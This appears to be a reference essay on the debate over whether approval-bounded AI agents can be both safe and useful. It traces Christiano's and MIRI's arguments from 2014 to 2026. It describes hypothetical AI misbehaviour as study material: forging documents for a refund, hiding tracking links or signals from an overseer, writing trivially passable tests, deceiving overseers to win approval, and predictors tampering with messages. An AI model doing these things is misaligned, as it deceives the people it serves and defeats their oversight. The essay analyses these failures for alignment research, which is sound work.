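# The Objection That Approval-Bounded AI Agents Are Either Safe or Useful, but Not Both

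## What an approval-bounded agent is and what the objection says

An approval-bounded agent is an AI system that takes only the actions its overseer would approve of. The overseer is a person, possibly helped by AI systems, whose judgement of an action trains the agent or limits what it may do. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want), developed the main design of this kind during the 2010s and called it the approval-directed agent. He hoped such agents would be safe without anyone having to write all human values into a machine.

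Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, think this hope is misplaced. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have argued this most forcefully. In their view, an agent that does only what a human can understand and endorse is too weak for the few tasks where a very capable AI would determine whether humanity survives. They also think that once an agent is strong enough for those tasks, human approval no longer shows whether it is safe.

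### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano explains his design in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the alignment reference site Arbital, using a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur could answer questions in plain English, the question would be roughly "What rating from 0 to 1 would Hugh give this action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide?"

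Arthur mostly works from predictions of how Hugh would rate its actions. It has no goal of its own in the world. In chess, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even where Hugh is wrong, whereas a goal-directed program chooses moves in order to win. Christiano concludes that Arthur's decisions can be no better than the less able of the two could make, because Arthur makes a move only if it looks good to both.

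Hugh would want such an agent partly because it saves him work. One Hugh can oversee any number of Arthurs, and his imagined self can think about each decision for far longer than the real one could, with help from computers and assistants. Hugh can also judge in finer detail. If he rates how a chess program explores the tree of possible moves, and the program makes billions of these small choices, it may play much better than he does. Christiano adds that one approval-directed agent could help Hugh oversee a stronger successor, and much of the later argument depends on that suggestion.

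How much risk Arthur takes depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. Christiano imagines Arthur at a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, since crossing is the action most likely to be best. To prevent this, Hugh has to base his ratings on what Arthur knew beforehand and penalize a collapse far more heavily than needless caution. Arthur then takes on some of Hugh's attitude to risk, provided Hugh thinks to express it in his ratings.

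Christiano later placed the design in a wider class, which he described in Arbital's *Act based agents*. An act-based agent serves its user's short-term preferences about what to do next and has no long-term goal of its own. The class also includes agents that imitate what the user would do and agents that learn what the user wants in the short run. Christiano admits that the boundary of the class is vague. A chess player has preferences about this move, keeping the bishop, winning the game and living a fulfilling life, and Christiano could not say exactly where in that range the important change happens.

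### Why Christiano expected it to be safe

The usual fear about advanced AI is that a machine with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, since correction would stop it from reaching that goal. Relying on approval requires much less precision. Christiano claims that an agent needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they would not approve of being killed. He pictures the right interpretation of human preferences as the centre of a large crater. An agent anywhere in the crater asks the user what to do and does not manipulate them, and those habits lead it towards the centre over time.

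Christiano (2017), *Corrigibility*, uses the term for an agent's disposition to accept correction, keep its overseer informed and leave the overseer in control. Yudkowsky introduced the concept to AI, and other writers often discuss it only in relation to off-switches. Christiano makes the same argument about deception. He argues that predicting whether a plan would mislead Hugh is easier than devising the deceptive plan, so an agent clever enough to deceive Hugh is also clever enough to know that he would object. He adds that a roughly corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible, because even an agent that understands Hugh's wishes poorly can tell that he would like it to understand them better.

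Mistakes should also do less damage. If Hugh feels apathetic and rates everything carelessly, he gets a lazy agent, and he will probably notice.

An agent that seeks high ratings from its overseer, Hugh, might get them by tricking him. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) restates the intended answer, which he takes from Abram Demski. If the agent scores a plan by the rating Hugh will give after the plan has run, brainwashing Hugh scores very well. If it scores the plan by what Hugh thinks of it now, brainwashing scores badly, so the agent rejects it. Issa Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects doubts about whether anyone can build the second sort of agent. It notes that an agent that maximises approval is still maximising something, and that the best way to predict Hugh might involve creating goal-directed processes inside the agent.

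Those doubts are about safety. The complaint that approval-bounded agents are too weak survives even if Christiano can answer every one of them.

### Approval and outcomes: the case of a refund

To see what approval changes, suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to get a refund for a flight she could not take. The agent has to read the fare rules, write to the airline, answer its questions and check that the payment arrives.

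Outcome-based training rewards the agent for the final result, which here is the refund. Over thousands of practice claims, letters that mention a funeral may bring in more refunds, especially if the agent sends a forged notice when the airline asks for proof. The reward for the refund reinforces both steps, so the training teaches the agent to forge documents even though nobody intended it to.

Under approval, the traveller scores each step by itself. She reads the draft letter, sees that it mentions a funeral that never took place, and gives it a low score. A later refund doesn't raise that score, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a lie in one step for use in the next. Training that scores each action without counting its later consequences is called myopic.

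The same arrangement can also exclude a good idea. Suppose airlines pay far more often when a letter cites an obscure clause of an aviation treaty. The traveller has never heard of the treaty, so she takes the citation for padding and marks it down unless the agent can explain why it belongs there. An outcome-trained agent would find the clause and keep it, whether or not anyone knew why it works.

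Google DeepMind researchers have given this contrast a precise form. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent in situation s₁ chooses the action a₁ that maximises the expected value of

r(s₁, a₁) + γ·r(s₂, a₂) + γ²·r(s₃, a₃) + …

where r is the reward for a step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later steps. Their own method cuts the sum off after the current step and adds an overseer's forecast:

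rᴵ(s₁, a₁) + rᴬ(s₁, a₁)

The term rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. A person, a trained model, or a whole research project may supply the approval, but it must not depend on observing what the action led to. The agent's foresight about the task is then limited to what makes sense to the overseer. In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training it learned to write test cases that were trivial to pass, and with approval it did not.

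Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings at the moment of choice, whereas here the ratings shape the agent during training, but the limit is the same. Farquhar and colleagues' method keeps the agent to strategies that human experts can understand. They acknowledge that this may prevent it from learning excellent strategies that nobody understands, as well as harmful ones. They do not recommend the method for present systems, whose dangers they judged in early 2025 to be limited. The method also leaves some dangers in place. A single letter that fools the traveller still earns a high mark, and an agent may have picked up bad habits from another part of its training.

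### The objection in four steps

Laid out as an argument, the MIRI objection runs as follows.

1. Approval makes an agent safe only where the overseer can judge the action.
2. The work that matters most needs actions that the overseer cannot judge.
3. So an agent that keeps to actions the overseer can judge cannot do that work.
4. And an agent that can do that work takes actions the overseer cannot judge, where approval no longer makes it safe.

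Steps 3 and 4 follow from the two premises above them, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find fault with a premise.

Christiano concedes much of premise 1. He writes in the Arbital essay that all act-based agents share a fundamental drawback, which is that they have only as much foresight as the user, and that "in some sense this is why they are robust." This concession gives the objection its force. The agent is safe because it does nothing Hugh would not endorse, and it is weak for the same reason. If the weakness were a side effect, an engineer might remove it and keep the safety.

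The clearest illustration of premise 2 comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game struck top players as a blunder until they later understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues note that an overseer could not have predicted how good the move was, so an approval-bounded AlphaGo would presumably have played something else. Go games are at least scored without error. In open-ended work, a baffling action may be a discovery or a bad action that exploits a fault in the scoring, and the overseer often cannot tell which. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers a plan that uses concepts no living engineer has met. A learned model of the present supervisor could not usefully evaluate that plan.

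Yudkowsky puts the dilemma more bluntly in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He predicts that Christiano's scheme will never get started if its builders wait until they can meet its enormous demands for computation and human samples, will fail if they use weak AIs, and will kill them if they use a superintelligence.

Both premises contain a vague phrase. In premise 1, "can judge" might mean what Hugh can judge alone in an afternoon, or what he can judge with a year and a thousand AI assistants. The premise is far more damaging on the first reading. "The work that matters," in premise 2, is even vaguer. Nobody denies that an approval-bounded agent could handle a refund, but Yudkowsky generally has in mind what he calls a pivotal act, which greatly improves humanity's position, for example by preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI. If the phrase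 means a more modest task, premise 2 may be false.

### Two thresholds and four kinds of reply

A design's guarantee threshold is the highest capability at which its safety argument still holds. A task's usefulness threshold is the lowest capability that suffices for it. The objection is that, for approval-bounded agents and the tasks that matter, the guarantee threshold is lower than the usefulness threshold, so any agent capable enough to do the task is too capable for its safety argument to hold.

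This framing is a simplification. Capability has several dimensions, and Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* mentions designs that would know a great deal about matter and very little about minds. Safety may also decline gradually as capability grows. Farquhar and colleagues describe a frontier along which developers trade the chance of brilliant novelty against stronger evidence that the agent's actions do good. Developers who see the tradeoff this way will ask how much evidence a given task warrants, and may never face a dilemma. Yudkowsky expects a more sudden loss of safety, since he thinks a small flaw in a very powerful system is enough to kill its operators.

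A defender can answer the objection in four ways: by raising the guarantee threshold, lowering the usefulness threshold, combining many systems that each stay below the guarantee threshold, or changing the world so that less capability is enough.

Raising the guarantee threshold means making Hugh a better judge. Christiano thinks Hugh needs only to stay "within striking distance" of the AI. It would be fine, for example, if a person took a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in seconds. To improve Hugh's judgment, Christiano proposes amplification, in which an overseer uses many copies of a weaker system to do what neither could do alone. A personal assistant might give one copy the calendar and another the budget, then use both answers to decide. Such a team is slow and uses a lot of compute, so distillation trains one fast model to reproduce what the team does. The next team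 then uses copies of that model. Repeating the two steps is called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

Combining many limited systems relies on the same machinery, but the hope is that no single part ever has to pass its own guarantee threshold. The ideal case is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine that imitates how that person would answer if they had the machine. The result is an endless tree of people who put sub-questions to copies of themselves. Christiano uses it as a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgement. Both sides agree that safe parts alone do not make a safe whole, but they disagree about what else is needed.

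Choosing an easier task lowers the usefulness threshold. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, defends what he calls "AI for AI safety" in essays that include *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He proposes that people use AIs they can still control to improve the situation, above all by making the next generation of AIs safe. An AI that speeds up alignment research may need far less ability than one that performs a pivotal act.

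One reply to the objection is political. How capable a careful project's AI must be depends partly on how fast careless projects are moving, so if governments held everyone back, slow and modest systems might be enough. Yudkowsky accepts this reasoning but doubts that governments would do it. He says he could take an interest in a scheme that ran about 20 times slower than its unsafe rivals, but one that ran a million times slower would need worldwide surveillance by great powers far wiser than today's. He asked Christiano to address the technical objections first. Christiano replied that their disagreement was almost entirely technical anyway, and that he thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the plan fail.

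## How the disagreement between MIRI and Christiano developed, 2014 to 2026

Christiano published the approval-directed design in December 2014, while he was a doctoral student in learning theory. He raised the worry that such agents might be too weak himself, in the same essay, which survives on Arbital. One of the three "big concerns" at its end is whether an approval-directed agent is generally as useful as a goal-directed one, or whether it needs an extremely powerful overseer. He called himself cautiously optimistic, and thought it more important to find out whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour appearing inside it. He hoped the agent's internal decisions could also be based on approval, so that it would perform a calculation because its overseer would rate that step highly.

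This hope depended on designers controlling how the agent thinks. In 2014 Christiano doubted that a black-box search, which tries out many candidate programs and keeps those that behave well, could produce approval-directed agents. He also thought AI was unlikely to arrive that way. Within about two years he had changed his mind. In a note added to the essay, he wrote that black-box search, or gradient descent (the method of small repeated adjustments that trains neural networks), could probably produce such agents after all, and that this case was now his main priority. He then had to explain how an overseer could trust a system whose workings nobody had designed.

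### Arguments on Arbital, and a concession in 2016

Over the next two years Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in the comments on Arbital, often about what Yudkowsky then called a genie. A genie is an AI that carries out short-term orders from its operators, keeps side effects small and reports any large effects it expects so that people can check them. Christiano proposed a variant that would consult a person only occasionally and otherwise act on its prediction of what that person would say.

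Here Christiano argued that a genie would be too weak because it needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision. He thought this would soon become impractical and leave the genie far behind its rivals, with little extra safety. Yudkowsky thought the extra safety was large. He could imagine an AI that made a burrito cautiously without being able to predict what people would think of AI burrito-making in the long run. Predicting people well enough to act without consulting them seemed to him a much harder problem. He gave better than even odds that an AI deciding for itself what is good in the long term would be a lot harder to build than a genie.

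Yudkowsky mostly agreed with Christiano that replacing the human with a prediction would be safe if the prediction were really accurate, and not merely reasonable given past data. He expected that condition to fail for most genies worth building. Christiano replied that errors in predicting humans would look like ordinary mistakes and would not turn the system towards an alien goal.

Yudkowsky supplied the name "act-based" for the wider class of agents, as Christiano acknowledges on Arbital. In a comment on the same page, Christiano reports Yudkowsky's objection to the claim that such agents are robust. Yudkowsky argued that a system that predicts humans might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises some measure of value, get the measure slightly wrong, and kill its users because doing so scores best on that measure. Christiano wrote that he was "not impressed". He said a person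 would find this prediction comically bad, and he doubted that a capable machine would find the mistake much harder to notice.

In early 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, brought the dispute closer to Soares's concerns by publishing notes of a conversation on act-based and goal-directed systems. The argument in them was that a machine able to predict people making plans must itself plan, so its builders need to understand planning before they can build it safely. Christiano conceded more than he had before, calling the argument mostly right. He said that building a good predictor of intelligent agents probably means building something that chooses its thoughts for their consequences, and that this offers just as much opportunity for disaster as building a general AI. Even if nobody builds in the planning deliberately, it will probably be there anyway, and nobody will understand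 it.

Christiano disagreed with MIRI about what to do about this. He wanted to solve the safety problems of existing machine learning before worrying about later techniques, and he thought an agent that defers to people could correct early mistakes in its reasoning. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky thought the hardest problems would come from new techniques, so the effort should go to those problems. Taylor defended the planning argument in the discussion but said she was not completely convinced by it.

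MIRI also tried working on machine learning for a time. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas, including ways to avoid harm when a system's objective does not quite match what its designers meant.

### From ALBA to the 2018 exchange

In February 2016 Christiano published ALBA, his first explicit proposal for building a sequence of increasingly capable aligned systems. It turned a passing suggestion in the 2014 essay into a procedure, which developed into IDA. In a 2017 discussion of MIRI's research, Christiano argued that amplification was the easier problem in a formal sense, because MIRI needed to break thinking into steps that a transistor can perform, while he needed only steps that a person can perform.

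Yudkowsky wrote "Challenges" in March 2018 and published it that May. The version on MIRI's website includes Christiano's replies between the paragraphs and shows how much each man was willing to concede.

Christiano gave up on large ensembles. He had earlier suggested training about a million varied predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one would predict honestly. The overseers would compare the predictors, test their disagreements against real people and throw out those that proved unfaithful. Yudkowsky objected that this meant a millionfold loss of efficiency, and estimated that weeding out the bad predictors might take 14 million samples, each a day of a person's thinking. Christiano thought clever mathematics could reduce this to a small fixed number of samples per bad predictor. But he had become pessimistic about the approach for other reasons, and suspected that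 a million predictors would be too few anyway. He now put more hope in verification and in transparency, meaning methods for inspecting the inside of a model.

Yudkowsky gave credit for a different idea, exact imitation of a trustworthy person. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as sending hidden phone signals. Exact imitation would avoid this difficulty, because the output would have only the properties that the person's output has. Yudkowsky called a thought that squarely attacks any alignment difficulty "a large and unusual accomplishment", and said that this one might prove vital. He still denied that the scheme worked. He thought an AI able to imitate people that closely would already be dangerously powerful.

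Christiano replied that he didn't think perfect imitation was plausible either, and that his scheme did not rely on it, although it was the idea Yudkowsky most admired. He was relying instead on informed oversight (giving the overseer enough insight into an agent's reasoning to judge it) and on methods for making systems reliable in the worst case. He wrote that he would be largely convinced he was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible.

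Christiano mostly accepted the difficulties as legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them, though not with his description of Christiano's beliefs. He did not see why overcoming them should be about as hard as solving alignment from scratch. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not point to any MIRI paper that works to align an advanced AI, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano said he could use. Christiano, however, thought MIRI's mathematical research on decision theory and logical uncertainty put off the main problems.

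MIRI and Christiano disagreed about whether many limited agents can do hard intellectual work together without running a process that none of them understands, and they left that question open for experiment. Christiano proposed finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running experiments on those.

### Zhu's FAQ and Christiano's own statement of the dilemma

Yudkowsky had complained that he could not find one consistent version of the scheme to criticise. In July 2018 Alex Zhu, an outside reader who had questioned Christiano many times, tried to supply one in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. Christiano asked Zhu to correct serious errors in earlier drafts, then endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable representation of his views. Those errors suggest that Yudkowsky's complaint had some merit, since Zhu was sympathetic and had access to Christiano.

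According to the FAQ, imitation in IDA mostly helps to get each new agent started, although IDA is commonly pictured as a chain of ever-better imitations. Most of the assurance comes from rewarding the agent for approved actions and comprehensible explanations, and from occasional thorough audits with heavy penalties for subversion. Zhu adds that the trained agents are general reinforcement learners, whose thinking need not resemble the tree of consulting humans in HCH. This makes the scheme look less like the one Yudkowsky praised and much more dependent on the audits.

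Zhu lists Christiano's most important open problems, which include obtaining worst-case guarantees, extracting useful information from a model's cognition and making corrigibility precise. The last problem on the list is whether people can break up every task they care about without in effect building an AI out of "human transistors", people who carry out steps of a computation that none of them understands. Yudkowsky had raised this problem as an objection. Zhu said the agenda was "not very close" to completion.

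Yudkowsky responded in a long comment on the FAQ. He granted one of Christiano's main claims, that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values. But he denied that a system could easily learn this core from human-labelled examples, because he thought deference to others was unnatural for a capable mind. Christiano had said he would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if corrigibility proved unlearnable, so the two at least agreed that the question was important to that agenda.

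That autumn Christiano described the usefulness problem himself on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, he said, they permanently rule out a large range of things the AI could do. MIRI's researchers could have agreed with that statement, but Christiano took it as a reason to build better overseers.

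### Amplification at MIRI, and Christiano's turn away from it

Evan Hubinger joined MIRI as a researcher in 2019 and worked on amplification there, so the disagreement was not simply between two opposed camps. In 2020 he published an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, several of them based on amplification. For each he asked whether the training aimed at the right objective, whether the trained system would adopt that objective, and whether the method could compete with unsafe ones in cost and performance. He treated amplification as a serious candidate with unsolved problems. That December, MIRI told its supporters that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

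Christiano was changing course as well. He left OpenAI, where he had run the language model alignment team, and in 2021 founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he worked on ways to align future machine learning systems with human interests (Filan 2021). That December he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, on how to train a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer. They considered having AI systems help people to understand as much as the model does, which is close to the purpose of amplification. They rejected this as a solution for the worst case because gradient descent might find ways of predicting the world before people and their AI assistants could work them out. This moved Christiano towards MIRI's position, but the three did not claim that the worst case was likely, and he did not say that amplification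 would fail in practice.

MIRI held a series of written debates in late 2021, later published as the MIRI conversations. Christiano argued with Yudkowsky mainly about how suddenly AI would advance, while Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind took on most of the debate about safe but limited systems. By then the question had mostly shifted from whether IDA could reach superhuman ability to whether a less dangerous AI could do enough alignment research to matter.

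In the log by Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah wrote in a draft summary of the debate that Yudkowsky considered it plausible but unlikely that an AI could be weak enough to be safe and still do world-saving work. Yudkowsky rejected even that, comparing such systems to "nonwet water". Shah pointed out that Yudkowsky had earlier ranked the idea among the more plausible miracles one could hope for. Shah agreed emphatically that high-impact plans require reasoning about consequences and that this reasoning is frightening. But he thought restrictions on an AI might keep working up to the level of intelligence a pivotal act requires. He also regretted that the debate had not spent longer on alignment research, which he saw as a major point of disagreement.

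### 2022 and after

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which denied that any "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning a pivotal act that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. Christiano replied two weeks later with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that AI systems might well disempower humanity deliberately, that this could happen abruptly, and that much alignment work avoids the key difficulties. But he thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided, and that AI would contribute a great deal to research before it could overpower everyone. He also thought that checking work is usually much easier than producing it, and the case for approval still depends on this belief.

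Soares discussed AI-assisted research with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, who published an account in March 2023. They made the disagreement more precise but did not settle it.

In April 2023 Christiano was still far less pessimistic than MIRI. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, whereas Yudkowsky thought catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely if AI development continued. By then ARC was also testing whether frontier models had dangerous abilities, and the team doing this became the independent organisation METR later that year. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, to design and run tests of frontier models. His work had moved from developing a method for building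 safe superhuman AI towards finding out what existing systems can do.

MIRI's change was larger. Early in 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Neither has moved towards Christiano's view on whether safe systems can do the decisive work, but their advice has changed. In 2018 Yudkowsky wanted donors to fund Christiano's attempt, and by 2025 he and Soares wanted governments to stop all such attempts.

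Hubinger left MIRI for the AI company Anthropic in 2023 and has since studied how deceptive behaviour can survive safety training. In March 2026 Byrnes, who doubts that IDA can work, argued that approval-directed agents, the design from 2014, deserve attention without it. Christiano had spent years trying to show that approval could be scaled up through amplification, and Byrnes's post reopens the question of how useful approval is if it can't.

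## MIRI's case that the safe agents are too weak

Yudkowsky's 2018 case against Christiano's scheme, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, focuses on imitation, in which a model learns to do what a particular person would do. An imitator is about the safest approval-bounded agent anyone has proposed, because its overseer would approve of actions she would have taken herself. Yudkowsky's arguments from 2021 and 2022 drop imitation and apply to any agent that can make plans good enough to change the world.

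### Exact imitation and the X-and-only-X problem

Yudkowsky says he would be more or less happy to give Christiano, or the researcher Carl Shulman, the keys to the universe, and would expect to get them back. In his view, an exact copy of either man would deserve the same trust, but a model trained by reinforcement learning to win that man's approval would not.

Training for ratings runs into what Yudkowsky calls the X-and-only-X problem. X is a property that developers can check and therefore train for, but they want an output optimised for X and nothing else. Developers can score the Rubik's Cube program on whether it solves the cube and how many moves it takes, but the score stays the same if the program also sends out hidden phone signals. They cannot penalise every hidden purpose because nobody can list them all.

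For an approval-bounded agent, X is a high rating from the overseer. A refund letter might please the traveller from the earlier example and also contain a link that tracks whoever opens it. If she doesn't know to look for the link, her rating won't discourage the agent from including it.

Yudkowsky also argues that careful teams would fall behind careless ones. A careless team can plug in its test for X and start training, while a careful team has to solve new problems first. He thinks it extremely plausible that all such added difficulties together would delay the careful team by about two years. He doesn't derive this figure, so it is best read as a guess.

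Christiano replies that the problem is that reinforcement learning, though it optimises the agent only for X, is liable to produce an agent that itself pursues some other goal Y. If that is how hidden purposes arise, an overseer can look for them in the agent's reasoning as well as in its output. Christiano wants this overseer to be smarter than the agent. To show the overseer what the agent is thinking, the agent could, for example, share its internal weights with a second model that generates explanations. He would also look for situations in which the agent is especially likely to do harm, or for proof that it won't. He calls both of these hard problems, and both rely on amplification to supply the smarter overseer. So he doesn't claim that human approval alone solves X-and-only-X.

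### The imitation dilemma

Yudkowsky thinks that imitating a person exactly, even if it would be safe, is harder than outperforming them. It would take more skill to play Go so much like Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, that a scholar couldn't tell the difference than to beat him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A machine that copied a person perfectly would need all of that person's abilities on top of its own, and Yudkowsky concludes that it would be a superintelligence.

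The scheme is therefore circular, because it is meant to produce a safe and powerful AI but must start with a powerful AI that nobody has yet made safe. Developers might align the imitator by some other method, but Yudkowsky asks why they wouldn't then use that method directly. If they instead left the imitator unaligned and isolated it, he would forbid it even to choose which questions to put to people, so it would have to learn from a fixed set of examples. The scheme also involves a delay, during which someone else may build a dangerous AI that can't imitate anyone.

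The alternative is to accept a less exact copy that is easier to produce. How much safety remains depends on how the copy differs from the original. If developers knew that the copy was exactly Christiano with five fewer IQ points, Yudkowsky would still trust it not to hide phone signals in a Rubik's Cube solver. If they knew only that its outputs were numerically close to Christiano's, he would expect the guarantee to vanish quickly, since a clever adversary can do a lot of harm with small changes. If they knew only that people couldn't tell it from a human, they would have no protection against harm that people can't detect.

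Copying someone less able doesn't help much either, in his view. He considers imitations of people with an IQ of 90, each thinking for a single day. An AI that could imitate them so well that they remain decent inside an enormous, strange organisation would already be smart enough to trick its overseers in many ways. Later rounds require an even more capable AI, because it has to imitate whole teams of imitations.

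Yudkowsky argues for the first half of the dilemma, and Christiano accepts it. The second half assumes that the copy's errors will be hostile, which Yudkowsky doesn't defend in 2018. A copy that errs at random is a bad assistant, but its mistakes would add up to a hidden phone transmitter only if something in the learning system steered them. Yudkowsky expects such steering in any powerful learner trained by standard methods. Christiano wants to prevent it, so that imitations will "mess up all over the place" without optimising for anything harmful. A weaker copy would then be less competent but still safe. He hopes that informed oversight and methods for worst-case reliability would ensure this, but in 2018 neither existed in a form that could guarantee it.

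### Where the 14 million samples come from

Yudkowsky's estimate of 14 million samples applies to Christiano's earlier idea of training a million varied predictors and throwing out the unfaithful ones. The arithmetic is in MIRI's copy of the exchange.

Suppose a huge organisation of imitated people sends a quadrillion messages, and a bad predictor wants to tamper with a billion of them. It gives itself a one-in-a-million chance of replacing each of those, which yields about a thousand planted messages. Probabilities have to add up to one, so the predictor must take that millionth away from the messages the person might really send. Each comparison with a real person then lowers its odds of being the honest predictor by a factor of 999,999/1,000,000. After n comparisons the odds have fallen by

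(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

A million samples therefore cut the odds by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and seven million cut them by about a thousand. But there are a million predictors, and some can gamble by skewing their bets in different directions, as people might when guessing coin flips. About a thousand of them will get ahead by a thousand to one through luck. The overseers need another factor of a thousand to beat these, which brings the total to 14 million samples. Each sample is a person thinking for a day, so collecting them all would take one person about 38,000 years.

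With M predictors and an attack that needs probability p per message, the number of samples required is roughly ln(M)/p, so it depends far more on p than on M. If an attack needed a one-in-a-thousand chance per message, about 14,000 samples would be enough. Yudkowsky chose one in a million for illustration and didn't show that a thousand bad messages in a quadrillion would be enough to subvert the whole organisation. But he also suspected that the true number was 14 million samples for each bad predictor. His method also required comparing the predictors' complete tables of probabilities for every possible message, which no physical computer could hold.

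Christiano hoped to need only a fixed number of samples per bad predictor, and said that mathematical problems of this kind tend to be either impossible or far easier than the rest of alignment. Even one sample each would take nearly a million days of human thought if most of the million predictors were bad. But he had already lost faith in large ensembles, so Yudkowsky's estimate counts against a version of the scheme that Christiano was abandoning.

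### Yudkowsky's conditions for taking the scheme seriously

Near the end of the 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before he became practically interested in the scheme. He uses D for the degree of imperfection the scheme allows. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with that much imperfection, and a DD-imitation is an equally imperfect copy of a team of D-imitations. Christiano wrote most of his replies beside earlier passages, so the table pairs each condition with his relevant comment.

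| Yudkowsky's condition | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|
| AIs able to learn both kinds of imitation arrive before unaligned AIs end the world. | He gives no dates. He would use imperfect imitators and rely on amplification to make up for their mistakes. |
| Both kinds of imitation reliably keep the goodness of the people they copy. | The copies only need to be free of harmful optimisation. Oversight and reliability methods have to ensure that. |
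| Teams of copies are able enough for a pivotal act, and the alignment of the members governs the whole team. | This depends on whether people can divide up hard thinking. He proposes experiments. |
| Developers can trust a single powerful AI to imitate faithfully. | A smarter overseer, which the previous round supplies, would inspect the AI's reasoning. |
| Failing that, they can extract faithful imitation from many untrustworthy AIs, without impossible tables or a judge they must already trust. | This is another mathematical problem, but he thinks large ensembles are probably a dead end. |
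| The extraction needs only about 100 trustworthy people. Millions of samples would be acceptable with an organisation and a government fit to manage them, but not billions. | He expects a fixed number of samples per bad predictor. Needing a million people would not be a dealbreaker. |
| The slowdown is nearer 20 to 1 than 1,000,000 to 1. | He agrees that a millionfold slowdown is unacceptable and thinks even a tenfold one is almost certainly fatal. |

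Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about whether anyone can make an imperfect imitator trustworthy. The numbers explain little of their disagreement, since Christiano is stricter than Yudkowsky about speed. Yudkowsky adds that the method for making an imitator trustworthy would also align a powerful AI directly, which would make the imitation scheme pointless. But the method might work only for prediction, because developers can test a prediction of what a person will write against what the person writes, and they have no such test for a plan to reshape the world. Such a method could still be very useful.

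Together, these conditions explain why Yudkowsky could find no consistent version of the scheme, since repairing one part damages another. Imitation that uses less compute makes hidden purposes possible, and ruling them out takes a more exact imitator or many more tests. This is a fair reason to doubt the scheme, but it doesn't prove that no combination works. Yudkowsky allowed that he might be criticising a straw version of Christiano's view and that further insights might change the picture.

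### Why the danger would lie in the plans

The later argument is more general, since it applies to agents however people train them. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated it in two written sessions in September 2021, with Soares moderating. Ngo suggested that AIs that prove theorems, do science, or write plans for people to read might be far more capable than people without having goals about the world. All three would leave the acting to humans, as an approval-bounded agent partly does.

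Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world, whatever its designers call it. He was worried about the kind of work Ngo wanted these machines to do. To solve a hard practical problem, he argued, a system has to search through possible actions, predict where each would lead, score the results and output an action that scores well. He calls this consequentialism, in a sense unrelated to the ethical theory.

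To remove any suggestion of malice, he imagined a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips later. The machine has no mind, but it would still be deadly, because some outputs that kill the people nearby lead to more paperclips. He argued that a strong enough search would find the same outputs, because those outputs exist.

Ngo asked whether a planner could avoid this if it only wrote its plans down. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose which plans to write. If it picks plans that will make people press "approve", it is searching for ways to get the button pressed, and deceiving people is one of them. This is a good objection to an agent that maximises approval, but it doesn't apply to the design that Byrnes takes from Demski, in which the agent scores a plan by what its overseer thinks of it now.

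But Yudkowsky's second answer covers that design too. Even if the planner does exactly what its makers asked, its plans still have to lead to some particular outcome when people carry them out, or nobody would want them.

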